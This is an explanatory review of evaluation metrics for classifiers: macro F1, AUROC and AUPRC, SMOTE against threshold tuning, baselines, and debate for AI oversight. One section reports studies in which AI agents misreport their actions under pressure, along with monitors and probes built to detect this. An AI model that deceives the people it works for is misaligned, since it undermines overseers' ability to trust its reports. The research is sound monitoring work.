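The classifier scores slightly worse than the trivial rule on F1 for the positive class and much better on everything else. Most users would prefer the classifier, though someone who only needs to find positives and can tolerate false alarms might still prefer the trivial rule.

Macro-averaging gives each class the same weight, but not the same influence on the result. Lipton and colleagues consider a system that assigns two labels, one that applies to 50% of cases and one that applies to 10%. With no information about either label, the system can always assign both and score 0.67 on the common one and 0.18 on the rare one, an average of 0.42. Predicting the common label perfectly would raise the average to 0.59, while predicting the rare one perfectly would raise it to 0.83. Improving predictions for rare labels can therefore raise this metric much more than improving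 predictions for common ones.

The metric can also reward a system for assigning labels far too often. Lipton and colleagues trained a system to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms, then set its thresholds to maximise macro-averaged F1. The system had almost no useful information about some rare terms, so it scored best on them by assigning them very often. It tagged more than a third of the test articles with terms such as "Platypus", but this was not visible in the average over all the terms.

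Two different formulas share the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 of each class, as above. The other takes the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall over the classes. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the two scores can differ widely. Suppose 101 cases belong to class A and one to class B, and a classifier labels one case A, correctly, and the rest B. The F1 is 0.02 for each class, so the first formula gives 0.02. But precision is 1 for A and 0.01 for B, and recall is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Average precision and average recall are therefore both about 0.50, so the second formula also gives about 0.50.

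Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, quotes a competition team that tuned its system for one version of macro F1 and learned only later that the organisers used the other. He also reviewed 42 papers describing language-processing contests. Only ten gave a formula for their metric, and 31 gave no reason for choosing it or little more than that it was standard.

In one of these contests, systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. Two systems tied for first place on the official metric, macro-averaged recall, with 68.1%. If the eight best systems are ranked by accuracy instead, one of those winners drops to fifth, with 65.1%, and the system that officially came fifth rises to first, with 66.4%. The gaps are small, so a different sample of tweets might have changed either order. But the systems did perform differently across classes. The other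 joint winner labelled 88% of one class correctly and only 51% of another, while the system with the highest accuracy labelled between 64% and 70% of each class correctly.

### When ROC curves cross

Ranking metrics differ in how they combine the results at every threshold into one number. AUROC takes the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate (the share of negatives labelled positive). One ROC curve dominates another if its recall is at least as high at every false-positive rate and higher at some. The system with the dominating curve is therefore at least as good a choice whatever false-positive rate a user accepts.

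According to *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018), in practice two algorithms' curves cross more often than one dominates the other. In its example, one algorithm is better for users who can accept a false-positive rate above 0.2, and the other for users who need a lower rate. AUROC adds up the differences on both sides of the crossing, so it may give a higher score to a system that is worse in the only region that matters to a particular user.

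AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. It equals the mean precision over all levels of recall. Researchers often estimate it by average precision. For each positive case, they find the share of positives among the cases scored at least as high, then average these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is about the random score when prevalence is 30%, but about thirty times the random score when prevalence is 1%.

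Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, prove that a curve that dominates in ROC space also dominates in precision-recall space, and the reverse, as long as both systems rank the same cases. The proof compares the systems at equal recall:

1. Both systems have caught the same number of true positives.
2. If one has a lower false-positive rate, it has raised fewer false alarms, because the number of negatives is the same for both.
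3. With as many true positives and fewer false alarms, it has higher precision.

Each step also holds in reverse, so AUROC and AUPRC can disagree about two systems only if the systems' curves cross. In TabBioMed, the best system by AUROC differed from the best by AUPRC on 19 of the 48 datasets, so curves must have crossed on at least those 19.

Davis and Goadrich show how large the disagreement can be with an example of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives.

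| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Ranking II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Ranking I puts more than half of the positives near the very top but places the rest badly. The scores for ranking II match those of a list that spreads the 20 positives evenly among the 500 highest-scored negatives. Ranking I is better for a researcher who has time to check ten cases, since nearly all ten will be positive. A researcher who must find all 20 positives would do better with ranking II, which requires checking 520 cases, fewer than ranking I would.

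Software can also affect AUPRC, so two papers that calculate the area differently may not be comparable. Points on a ROC curve can be joined with straight lines, but Davis and Goadrich explain that precision doesn't change linearly between points on a precision-recall curve. Suppose a classifier has 5 true positives and 5 false alarms at one threshold, and 10 and 30 at the next. If false alarms increase at a steady rate between them, the classifier has 20 when it reaches 8 true positives. Its precision is then 0.29, but a straight line would give 0.35. In an extreme case with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, drawing straight lines gives an AUPRC of 0.50, while the correct method gives 0.031.

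### The case for AUPRC when positives are rare

Many researchers prefer AUPRC when positives are rare, because a low false-positive rate can still mean a great many false alarms. Sameni gives precision in terms of recall, the false-positive rate (FPR) and the prevalence:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

At the lower threshold, the example classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.13. At a prevalence of 10%, its precision is 0.40. If the prevalence fell to 1% and both rates stayed the same, the ROC curve would not change, but precision would fall to 0.06, with about 16 false alarms for every true positive.

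Maier-Hein and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated classifier for a rare condition. Its AUROC is 0.95, which suggests near-perfect discrimination, but its average precision is only 0.32. They argue that average precision is more informative in cancer screening because false alarms lead to unnecessary biopsies. They add that AUROC is easier to interpret, and recommend reporting both when neither is clearly better.

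Balanced accuracy has the same weakness as AUROC. In another of their examples, a classifier correctly identifies 10 of 11 positives but also labels 100 of 10,100 negatives as positive. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, but its precision is 0.09.

### Which mistakes each metric rewards fixing

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that AUPRC is generally the better metric for rare positives. They first rewrite both metrics as averages over the scores of the positive cases. For a positive case with score t, let FPR(t) be the share of negatives scored above t, and let L(t) be the share of all cases scored above t. Then

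AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / L(t).

Prevalence is the same for every system tested on the same data, so only the division by L(t) can make AUPRC and AUROC rank those systems differently. L(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so AUPRC penalises false positives there heavily, while AUROC weights all false positives equally.

McDermott and colleagues then define a mistake as a negative case ranked immediately above a positive one, and ask how much each metric rises if a method swaps the two. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, any such swap corrects one of 90,000 pairs, so AUROC always rises by 1/90,000. The rise in AUPRC depends on where the swap happens:

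| Positive case moves from | Positives ranked above it | Change in precision at that case | Rise in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th to 10th | 9 | 10/11 to 10/10 | 0.0009 |
| 501st to 500th | 90 | 91/501 to 91/500 | 0.000004 |

The swap near the top is worth 250 times as much. In most useful rankings, precision falls steadily from the top, so fixing a higher-scored mistake raises AUPRC by more. Their second theorem states that this is always true, but there are exceptions when precision improves further down the list. Suppose a ranking runs from the top as four negatives, two positives, a negative and a positive. Swapping the fourth and fifth cases raises precision at that positive from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050, while swapping the last two raises it from 3/8 to 3/7, a gain of 0.054.

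This pattern matters for fairness because if a condition is much more common in one group of patients than in another, most of the highest scores will belong to the more affected group, and so will the mistakes whose correction raises AUPRC most. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as prevalence in the less affected group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most involves only patients in the more affected group, provided the model's probabilities for the less affected group are accurate.

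One experiment tested this on simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. At each of 25 steps, the computer drew 15 small random reshufflings of the scores and kept the best. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking about equally in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. This is an extreme test because each group had only 100 cases, so the 1% group had about one positive.

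The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but when the prevalences differed more, AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than AUROC did. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the gap in prevalence.

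Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that called AUPRC the better metric for rare positives. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. Davis and Goadrich, the most common wrong citation, recommend looking at precision-recall curves when positives are rare. But a reader can focus on the relevant region of a curve and ignore the rest, which isn't possible with the area under it.

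These findings are compatible with the screening example. Maier-Hein and colleagues show that a high AUROC can give a false impression of how useful a classifier is, while McDermott and colleagues are concerned with which of two models a metric selects. The right metric for choosing between models depends on which cases the user will act on. A chemist who can test only the 20 most promising molecules should care most about mistakes at the top of the ranking, so AUPRC suits the task however common the useful molecules are. A doctor screening for a dangerous disease also needs to find patients who have it but received low scores, and AUPRC gives little weight to finding them. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which reports on a contest to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, likewise treats neither metric as generally preferable and notes that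 neither reflects the burden of false alarms.

A metric that matches the user's needs is of little help if it is too noisy to distinguish two models on the available data. In *Resolving power*, Beam (2023) measured how much each metric rises when a classifier improves, relative to how much it varies between samples. In his simulations, AUROC was usually better at telling similar classifiers apart, but AUPRC was better when the classifiers were already very good and positives were rare. He simulated improvement by adding a fixed amount to the score of every positive case, so the result might differ for a method that mainly improves the top of the ranking.

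### Recall at a low false-positive rate

When users can tolerate very few false alarms, evaluators can fix the false-positive rate at a low value and report recall at that rate. Developers of safety monitors for AI systems often need this, because a monitor that watches thousands of conversations is useless if most of its alarms are false.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how different a result can look under the two kinds of score. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures that might tempt an agent to misreport what it had done. Another AI model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and marked the false claims. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to detect these claims. The probe read the activations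 of a second model processing the transcript, not those of the agent.

On 37 runs with false claims and 295 without, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. A broader detector, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943.

| Permitted false-positive rate | Recall, false claims | Recall, broader detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 18% |
| 2% | 57% | 36% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% |

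A reader who saw only the AUROC would think the probe was nearly perfect, while one who saw only the first row would think it missed four in five deceptive runs. The estimates are rough, since the 19% is 7 of 37 runs and has a 95% interval of about 9% to 34%.

The two rates also use different units. Zhang and colleagues measure recall per run but set the false-positive rate per turn, and a run averages 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, a 2% rate would produce at least one in 28% of honest runs. The high AUROC makes that unlikely. The probe missed 16 of the 37 deceptive runs at this threshold, and every honest run with a false alarm must have scored higher than all 16. If the AUROC compares whole runs, at most about 5% of honest runs can have scored that high. At the 5% per-turn rate, the probe missed no deceptive runs, so this argument sets no limit, and independent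 false alarms would affect 56% of honest runs. Perfect recall may therefore come with false alarms in a large share of honest runs.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends partly on how common deception is. Suppose a detector catches 57% of deceptive runs and flags 5% of honest ones. Zhang and colleagues judged 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs to be deceptive, and at that rate about four in five alarms would be correct. For GPT-6 Astra the rate was 1.7%, so only about one in six alarms would be correct.

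The choice of false-positive rate can also decide whether a method seems to help. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests whether monitors of AI agents improve when they use a model's activations as well as its observable behaviour. On one dataset, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957. At a 5% limit on the false-positive rate, adding the activations raised recall by 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 43. At a 10% limit, the gain was 8 points, and the interval, from −2 to 22, included zero. The combined monitor's recall was 64% at the stricter limit and 74% at the looser one, below the 80% target the researchers had set in advance for both.

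A threshold chosen to meet a false-positive limit on one dataset won't match that limit exactly on another. On 762 new requests from a second dataset, with thresholds set for a 5% limit, the monitor without the activations had a false-positive rate of 3.3% and a recall of 62%. The combined monitor, which included the activations, had a false-positive rate of 2.1% and a recall of 71%. Comparing recall alone understates the combined monitor's advantage, because it also raised fewer false alarms. If its false-positive rate had been higher than the other monitor's, some of the gain in recall might have come from a lower threshold.

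## Test case: rebalancing training data for rare classes

A classifier that learns from very few positive cases often labels almost everything negative. A common remedy is to rebalance the training data by removing negatives or adding positives, while leaving the test data alone. The best-known way to add positives is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique). In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) count 34,416 works citing the original SMOTE paper. Studies disagree about whether SMOTE helps, partly because they use different metrics and set different thresholds for the baseline.

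### How SMOTE works

SMOTE treats each case as a point whose coordinates are its measurements. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, create new positives in four steps:

1. Take a positive case, x, and find its five nearest neighbours among the other positives.
2. Pick one of those neighbours, y, at random.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Add a new positive case at x + λ(y − x), a point on the line between the two.

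If x is (6, 4) and y is (4, 3), the difference is (−2, −1), and a λ of 0.5 puts the new case at (5, 3.5). Doing this twice for every positive triples the number of positives.

Duplicating the existing positives would also balance the data. But Chawla and colleagues found that a decision tree then draws small regions around the copies, while SMOTE's new points lead it to draw larger regions. SMOTE assumes that the space between two positives belongs to the positive class, which can be wrong if negatives lie there too.

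The original tests used simple classifiers on nine datasets. The baseline removed negatives at random, and the SMOTE runs did this and also added new positives. Chawla and colleagues report AUROC for the C4.5 decision tree on eight of the datasets. The best amount of SMOTE beat the baseline on all eight, by 0.001 to 0.008. However, they tried up to six amounts per dataset, and on three datasets only one of the five or six amounts beat the baseline. They also compared SMOTE with changing the tree's threshold, but only on one dataset, where SMOTE did better.

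### SMOTE against a tuned threshold

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, repeated the comparison with stronger classifiers. They tested seven:

- an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is a small neural network
- an SVM (support vector machine), which looks for a boundary between the classes
- a single decision tree
- AdaBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, which each combine many trees

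The study started with 128 datasets. It dropped 48 because CatBoost already had an AUROC above 0.99 on them without balancing, and another seven for technical reasons, which left 73. It used five oversamplers to balance the training data: random duplication, SMOTE and three SMOTE variants. Each combination was run seven times, with different random splits into training, validation and test data.

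The table gives average results with and without SMOTE. The tuned thresholds are those that gave the best F1 on the validation data.

| Classifier | F1 at 0.5, unbalanced | F1 at 0.5, SMOTE | F1 tuned, unbalanced | AUROC, unbalanced | AUROC, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 | 0.673 | 0.804 |
| SVM | 0.366 | 0.483 | Not possible | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 | 0.790 | 0.808 |
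| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.487 | 0.482 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.889 | 0.887 |

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, SMOTE raised F1 for every classifier. It raised CatBoost's F1 by 0.085, but tuning the threshold without SMOTE raised it by 0.088. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor tuned the threshold both with and without balancing, balancing helped only the MLP and the SVM. The SVM result is weak evidence for balancing, because the SVM produced only labels rather than probabilities, so its baseline had no threshold to tune.

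The threshold also changes which classifier looks best. Without balancing, AdaBoost has the highest F1 of the seven classifiers at a threshold of 0.5, but tuning the threshold puts CatBoost first and AdaBoost fourth.

On AUROC, SMOTE helped the MLP a lot and the next four classifiers a little. XGBoost gained 0.004, which was less than the standard deviation between repeats, but a small benefit is still possible. CatBoost lost 0.002. Elor and Averbuch-Elor conclude that balancing helps weak classifiers but not strong ones, though they decided which classifiers counted as weak partly after seeing the results. They introduce LightGBM as a state-of-the-art classifier, but group it with the weak ones when they discuss AUROC, the metric on which balancing helped it.

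### Why tuning can replace rebalancing

Elor and Averbuch-Elor explain their results with two ideas from statistics. The first is that a metric is proper if a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Suppose a case has a 10% chance of being positive and the model gives it a probability q. The expected squared error is

0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × q²,

which is lowest when q is 0.1.

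Balancing teaches a classifier different probabilities. If each positive appears w times in the training data, a classifier that learns perfectly will give a case with true probability p the probability

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 9, the classifier predicts 50% for a case whose true probability is 10%, and the expected squared error for that case rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The order of the cases stays the same, so AUROC does not change. A threshold of 0.5 now selects the cases that a threshold of 0.1 selected before, so for this ideal classifier, duplicating positives is an indirect way of lowering the threshold.

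Elor and Averbuch-Elor show that AUROC is also proper if the cases are independent draws from one population. A classifier whose probabilities are already close to the truth therefore has little AUROC to gain. A weaker one may rank cases better after training on a different mix of classes, but the theory does not predict when, and they leave the question open.

F1 is calculated from predicted labels, so the second idea is consistency. A training procedure is consistent for a metric if its score on that metric approaches the best possible one as the data grow. Most modern classifiers minimise log loss, a proper measure of error in their probabilities. Minimising log loss and then tuning the threshold on held-out data is consistent for F1, but keeping the threshold at 0.5 generally isn't. Lipton and colleagues' rule sets the threshold at half the best achievable F1, so a classifier that can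 reach 0.53, about CatBoost's average, should use a threshold near 0.27.

Balancing the data with SMOTE worsened CatBoost's overall log loss by 6%. The loss fell by 19% on positives but rose by 44% on negatives.

### Saturated datasets and settings chosen on test data

If balancing had no effect on the 48 saturated datasets that Elor and Averbuch-Elor dropped, including those datasets would have shrunk every average effect by about 40% without changing its sign.

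The rule for dropping datasets is better suited to CatBoost's AUROC results than to the other results. A dataset that is easy for CatBoost may still be hard for a decision tree, so the exclusions could hide some of the benefit to weak classifiers. F1 can also have much room for improvement when AUROC is high. For example, if 10 of 1,000 cases are positive, and nine negatives rank above all the positives while the rest rank below them, AUROC is 0.991 and the rule would drop the dataset, but the highest F1 at any threshold is only 0.69.

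The results above come from oversampler settings chosen on validation data. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor instead chose the settings with the best test scores, SMOTE and its variants had clearly higher AUROC than the baseline for every classifier, including XGBoost and CatBoost.

Much of this improvement may be luck. SMOTE's 20 settings and each classifier's four gave 80 combinations to choose from, while the baseline had only four. If all the combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 80 test scores would be about 2.4 standard errors too high, and the best of four only about 1.0. Similar settings give similar scores, so the real bias is probably smaller. Elor and Averbuch-Elor note that an expert might know good settings in advance, but they accept that overfitting could explain the gains.

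They also point out that the original SMOTE paper chose settings this way, as did György Kovács's 2019 comparison of 85 oversamplers. Of 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, 35 chose the new method's settings, or the amount of resampling, by looking at results on the evaluation data. The share rose from 36% of studies before 2010 to 54% of those since 2021.

### One fraud dataset and 45 other tasks

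Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, argues that the conclusion about whether SMOTE helps reverses between a popular fraud dataset and a wider set of tasks. The fraud dataset has 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent. Without SMOTE, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.861 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.859 with a tuned threshold. Adding SMOTE to the tuned threshold lowered F1 to 0.838.

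The loss of 2.3 points is about one standard deviation across the five test sets, so it is weak evidence of harm. Whether SMOTE appears to hurt also depends on the metric, since it lowered the forest's AUPRC from 0.847 to 0.837 but raised its AUROC from 0.973 to 0.979.

Across 45 other tasks and four kinds of classifier, SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised F1 by an average of 0.076 over the same classifiers with neither rebalancing nor tuning. Tuning alone raised it by 0.059, so SMOTE added only about 0.017. The median gain was 0.026 both for tuning alone and for tuning with SMOTE.

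| Classifier | F1 gain, tuning alone | F1 gain, SMOTE and tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.035 | 0.170 | +0.135 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |

All of SMOTE's extra gain comes from the MLP. For the other three classifiers, adding SMOTE to a tuned threshold lowers F1 by an average of 0.023. The random forest's reversal disappears when the baseline has a tuned threshold, because SMOTE then lowers its F1 by 0.021 on the fraud data and by 0.009 across the 45 tasks.

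For gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost and CatBoost, comparing against a tuned baseline reverses the conclusion in SMOTE's favor. On the fraud data, F1 without SMOTE was 0.589 at the default threshold and about 0.65 after tuning, while SMOTE and tuning together raised it to 0.842. SMOTE also raised AUROC from 0.791 to 0.972. The model trained without SMOTE had ranked the transactions badly, which changing the threshold could not have fixed.

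The 45 tasks are a narrow sample. A computer program generated 30 of them, and the other 15 come from three sources, including ten based on the same collection of handwritten digits. Musayev calls this the weakest part of the study. The narrow sample also makes the reported p-value for SMOTE, 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, hard to interpret, because the test treats results from closely related tasks as independent.

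### When rebalancing helps

Both studies support rebalancing when a classifier ranks cases badly without it, as the MLP did in Elor and Averbuch-Elor's study and gradient boosting did on the fraud data. A developer can check for this by comparing AUROC with and without SMOTE, but switching classifiers may help more. SMOTE raised the MLP's average AUROC to 0.804, while CatBoost reached 0.889 without it.

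A simple classifier doesn't necessarily need rebalancing. Logistic regression is the simplest of the four classifiers Musayev tested, and SMOTE reduced its F1 the most relative to tuning alone. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, tested ten strategies on 13 datasets. On most of them, training without rebalancing was competitive for logistic regression, LightGBM and tuned random forests.

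Rebalancing also helps when the metric is computed from predicted labels and the user cannot change the threshold, as with some older software. In *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, Liu and Luo (2026) found that SMOTE raised XGBoost's macro-averaged F1 from 0.61 to 0.68 on 34 two-class datasets. They describe no threshold tuning. With a strong classifier, duplicating rare-class examples may work about as well as SMOTE. In Elor and Averbuch-Elor's study, duplication gave CatBoost an F1 of 0.525 at the fixed threshold, versus 0.529 for SMOTE.

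There is much less reason to rebalance if the classifier already ranks well and the threshold can change. Abdelhamid and Desai (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, tested 15 classifiers on 30 datasets. Average F1 was 0.556 with no intervention, 0.605 with SMOTE and 0.617 with a tuned threshold. The difference between SMOTE and tuning was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. SMOTE had the highest F1 on 9 datasets and tuning on 12, so SMOTE may still be worth trying on a particular problem.

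SMOTE is a poor choice when people need the probabilities themselves, such as a patient's risk of a disease. In the same study, SMOTE worsened the average Brier score from 0.058 to 0.078 (lower is better), while tuning the threshold left the score unchanged.

Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 636 dataset-classifier pairs. SMOTE won on 83.5% of the pairs by G-mean, 61.8% by F1, 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by AUPRC. G-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of negatives labelled correctly. Depending on the metric, the same experiment could therefore suggest that SMOTE usually helps or usually hurts. Even on G-mean, its best metric, SMOTE scored about 0.04 lower than a tuned threshold when the classifier was a random forest or gradient boosting.

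## What the method is compared with

SMOTE looks useful compared with a classifier whose threshold stays at 0.5, but much less useful compared with one whose threshold is tuned. Researchers could choose other baselines too, and each comparison tests something different.

Suppose clerks sort complaints into two kinds. An AI system suggests a label for each complaint and explains it, and with this help the clerks get 74% right. Their manager could compare that score with any of these:

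| Comparator | Score | Effect in points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: clerks without help | 66% | +8 | Does the help make clerks more accurate? |
| A trivial rule: always choose the commoner kind | 60% | +14 | Do the labels show any skill? |
| Current practice: clerks with a checklist | 71% | +3 | Is it worth changing what the office does now? |
| The best tuned alternative: the AI system alone | 78% | −4 | Is there a better option? |
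| The same budget spent another way: a second clerk | 75% | −1 | Is this the best use of the money? |
| The method with one part removed: labels without explanations | 74% | 0 | Do the explanations add anything? |

All six effects are correct, and a salesman and a sceptic could each quote one honestly.

When a method is compared with nothing, its measured benefit includes the effect of everything that comes with it, such as extra time or information. Removing only one part of the method can make that part look less useful than it is. If the labels and the explanations give clerks the same information, removing either one doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 8 points.

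### People working with AI

In research on people who work with AI, switching between two comparators reverses the average result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The effects are in units of Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

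| The combination compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

Both results can hold because the better of the two is often the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single study, which used the same experimental design for both tasks:

| Task | People | AI | Together | Gain over people | Gain over the better one |
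|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The combination beat people alone by a wider margin on hotel reviews than on birds, but it beat the better of the two working alone only on birds.

The whole collection shows the same pattern. In experiments where the AI was better than people, the combination of the two beat people alone by 0.74 but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Where people were better, they are the baseline in both comparisons, and the combination beat them by 0.46. The combination therefore gained most over people on the tasks where it did worse than the AI alone.

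Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so poor judgement could easily lower the result below the AI's score alone. They did not test this explanation directly.

The right comparison depends on what the user is free to do. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital can't use the AI alone, so it should compare doctors who use the AI with doctors who don't. A firm that could automate the task should also compare the human-AI combination with the AI alone. The average effect of −0.23 is still a poor guide to any particular job, because the effect varied by type of task. It was −0.27 for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which supplied about 85% of the data, and 0.19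 for tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The interval for creative tasks includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

Picking the better of two noisy scores also makes the baseline slightly too strong, by about 0.56 standard errors on average if people and the AI are equally good. This bias is largest when the two scores are close, so it probably explains little of the loss in experiments where the AI was clearly ahead.

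A more serious objection is that the people in these experiments had little chance to learn how to use the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

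When the AI explained its suggestions but users got no feedback, the human-AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, but this estimate is based on only 24 effects and its interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues argue convincingly that the experiments tested untrained users, much as a fixed threshold tests an untuned classifier, but not yet that training would reverse the average result.

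### Debate between AI systems

AI researchers want to know how a person or a weak model could check a stronger model's answers. One proposal is debate, in which two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate is often compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. The experimenter assigns the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

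In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. The questions were about short stories that the judges couldn't read. They limited every transcript to 900 words so that debate couldn't win just by giving the judge more text.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
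|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with debate | 88% | 76% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Accuracy without help | 60% | 48% |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |
| Debate's lead over no help | 28 points | 28 points |

Debate seems to help model judges twice as much as human judges when compared with consultancy, but it seems to help both equally when compared with giving the judge no help.

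Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the work to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued the cases, and four models of varying strength judged them. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but its record against a judge who simply answered the question was mixed:

- When the answer depended on an article hidden from the judge, debate beat answering without the article for every judge except the weakest. Letting the judge read the article worked better still.
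- When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. The weakest judge, and the one as strong as the debaters, did better on their own.
- On questions with images, the difference was not significant.

An unaided judge is a weak baseline when the debaters have an article and the judge does not, since almost any quotation from the article should help. Tasks where the judge has the same information as the debaters are a fairer test of the arguments, and on those tasks debate helped little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training models to judge debates would improve the results, because current models have had much more practice at answering questions directly than at judging debates.

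They also concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, less than the human judges in Khan's experiment scored without help. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that beating consultancy mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

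Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, is a stronger comparator. In Kenton's experiments, the model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article. Open consultancy gave more accurate verdicts on these questions than a version of debate in which one debater made the same choice. But judges were much better at noticing the model's mistakes in debate than in open consultancy.

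Both can be true. Suppose that with consultancy a judge accepts 95% of the model's right choices and rejects 20% of its wrong ones, while with debate those figures are 85% and 50%.

| How often the model is right | Consultancy | Debate | Always accepting the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 67.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 75% |
| 88% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 88% |

The judge behaves the same way in every row, yet debate beats the baseline when the model is right half the time and falls below it when the model is right more than three-quarters of the time. In the last row, the judge would do best by accepting every answer the model gives. But accepting every answer gives no protection when the model is wrong or dishonest, which is the situation debate is meant for.

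Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose a different metric. They measure the probability the judge assigns to the answer a model argues for, once when that answer is true and once when it is false, then subtract the logarithm of the second probability from that of the first. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge that believes everything scores zero. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model, debate scored highest and consultancy scored lower than giving the judge no help.

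*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that an oversight method should have to beat simple deference to the model. The study tested two simple methods with human judges who knew the model was usually right, and found no overall advantage. However, showing the judges arguments for both answers improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

Removing parts of debate gives a better idea of why it works. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared it with three kinds of consultancy on 433 questions about stories:

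| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

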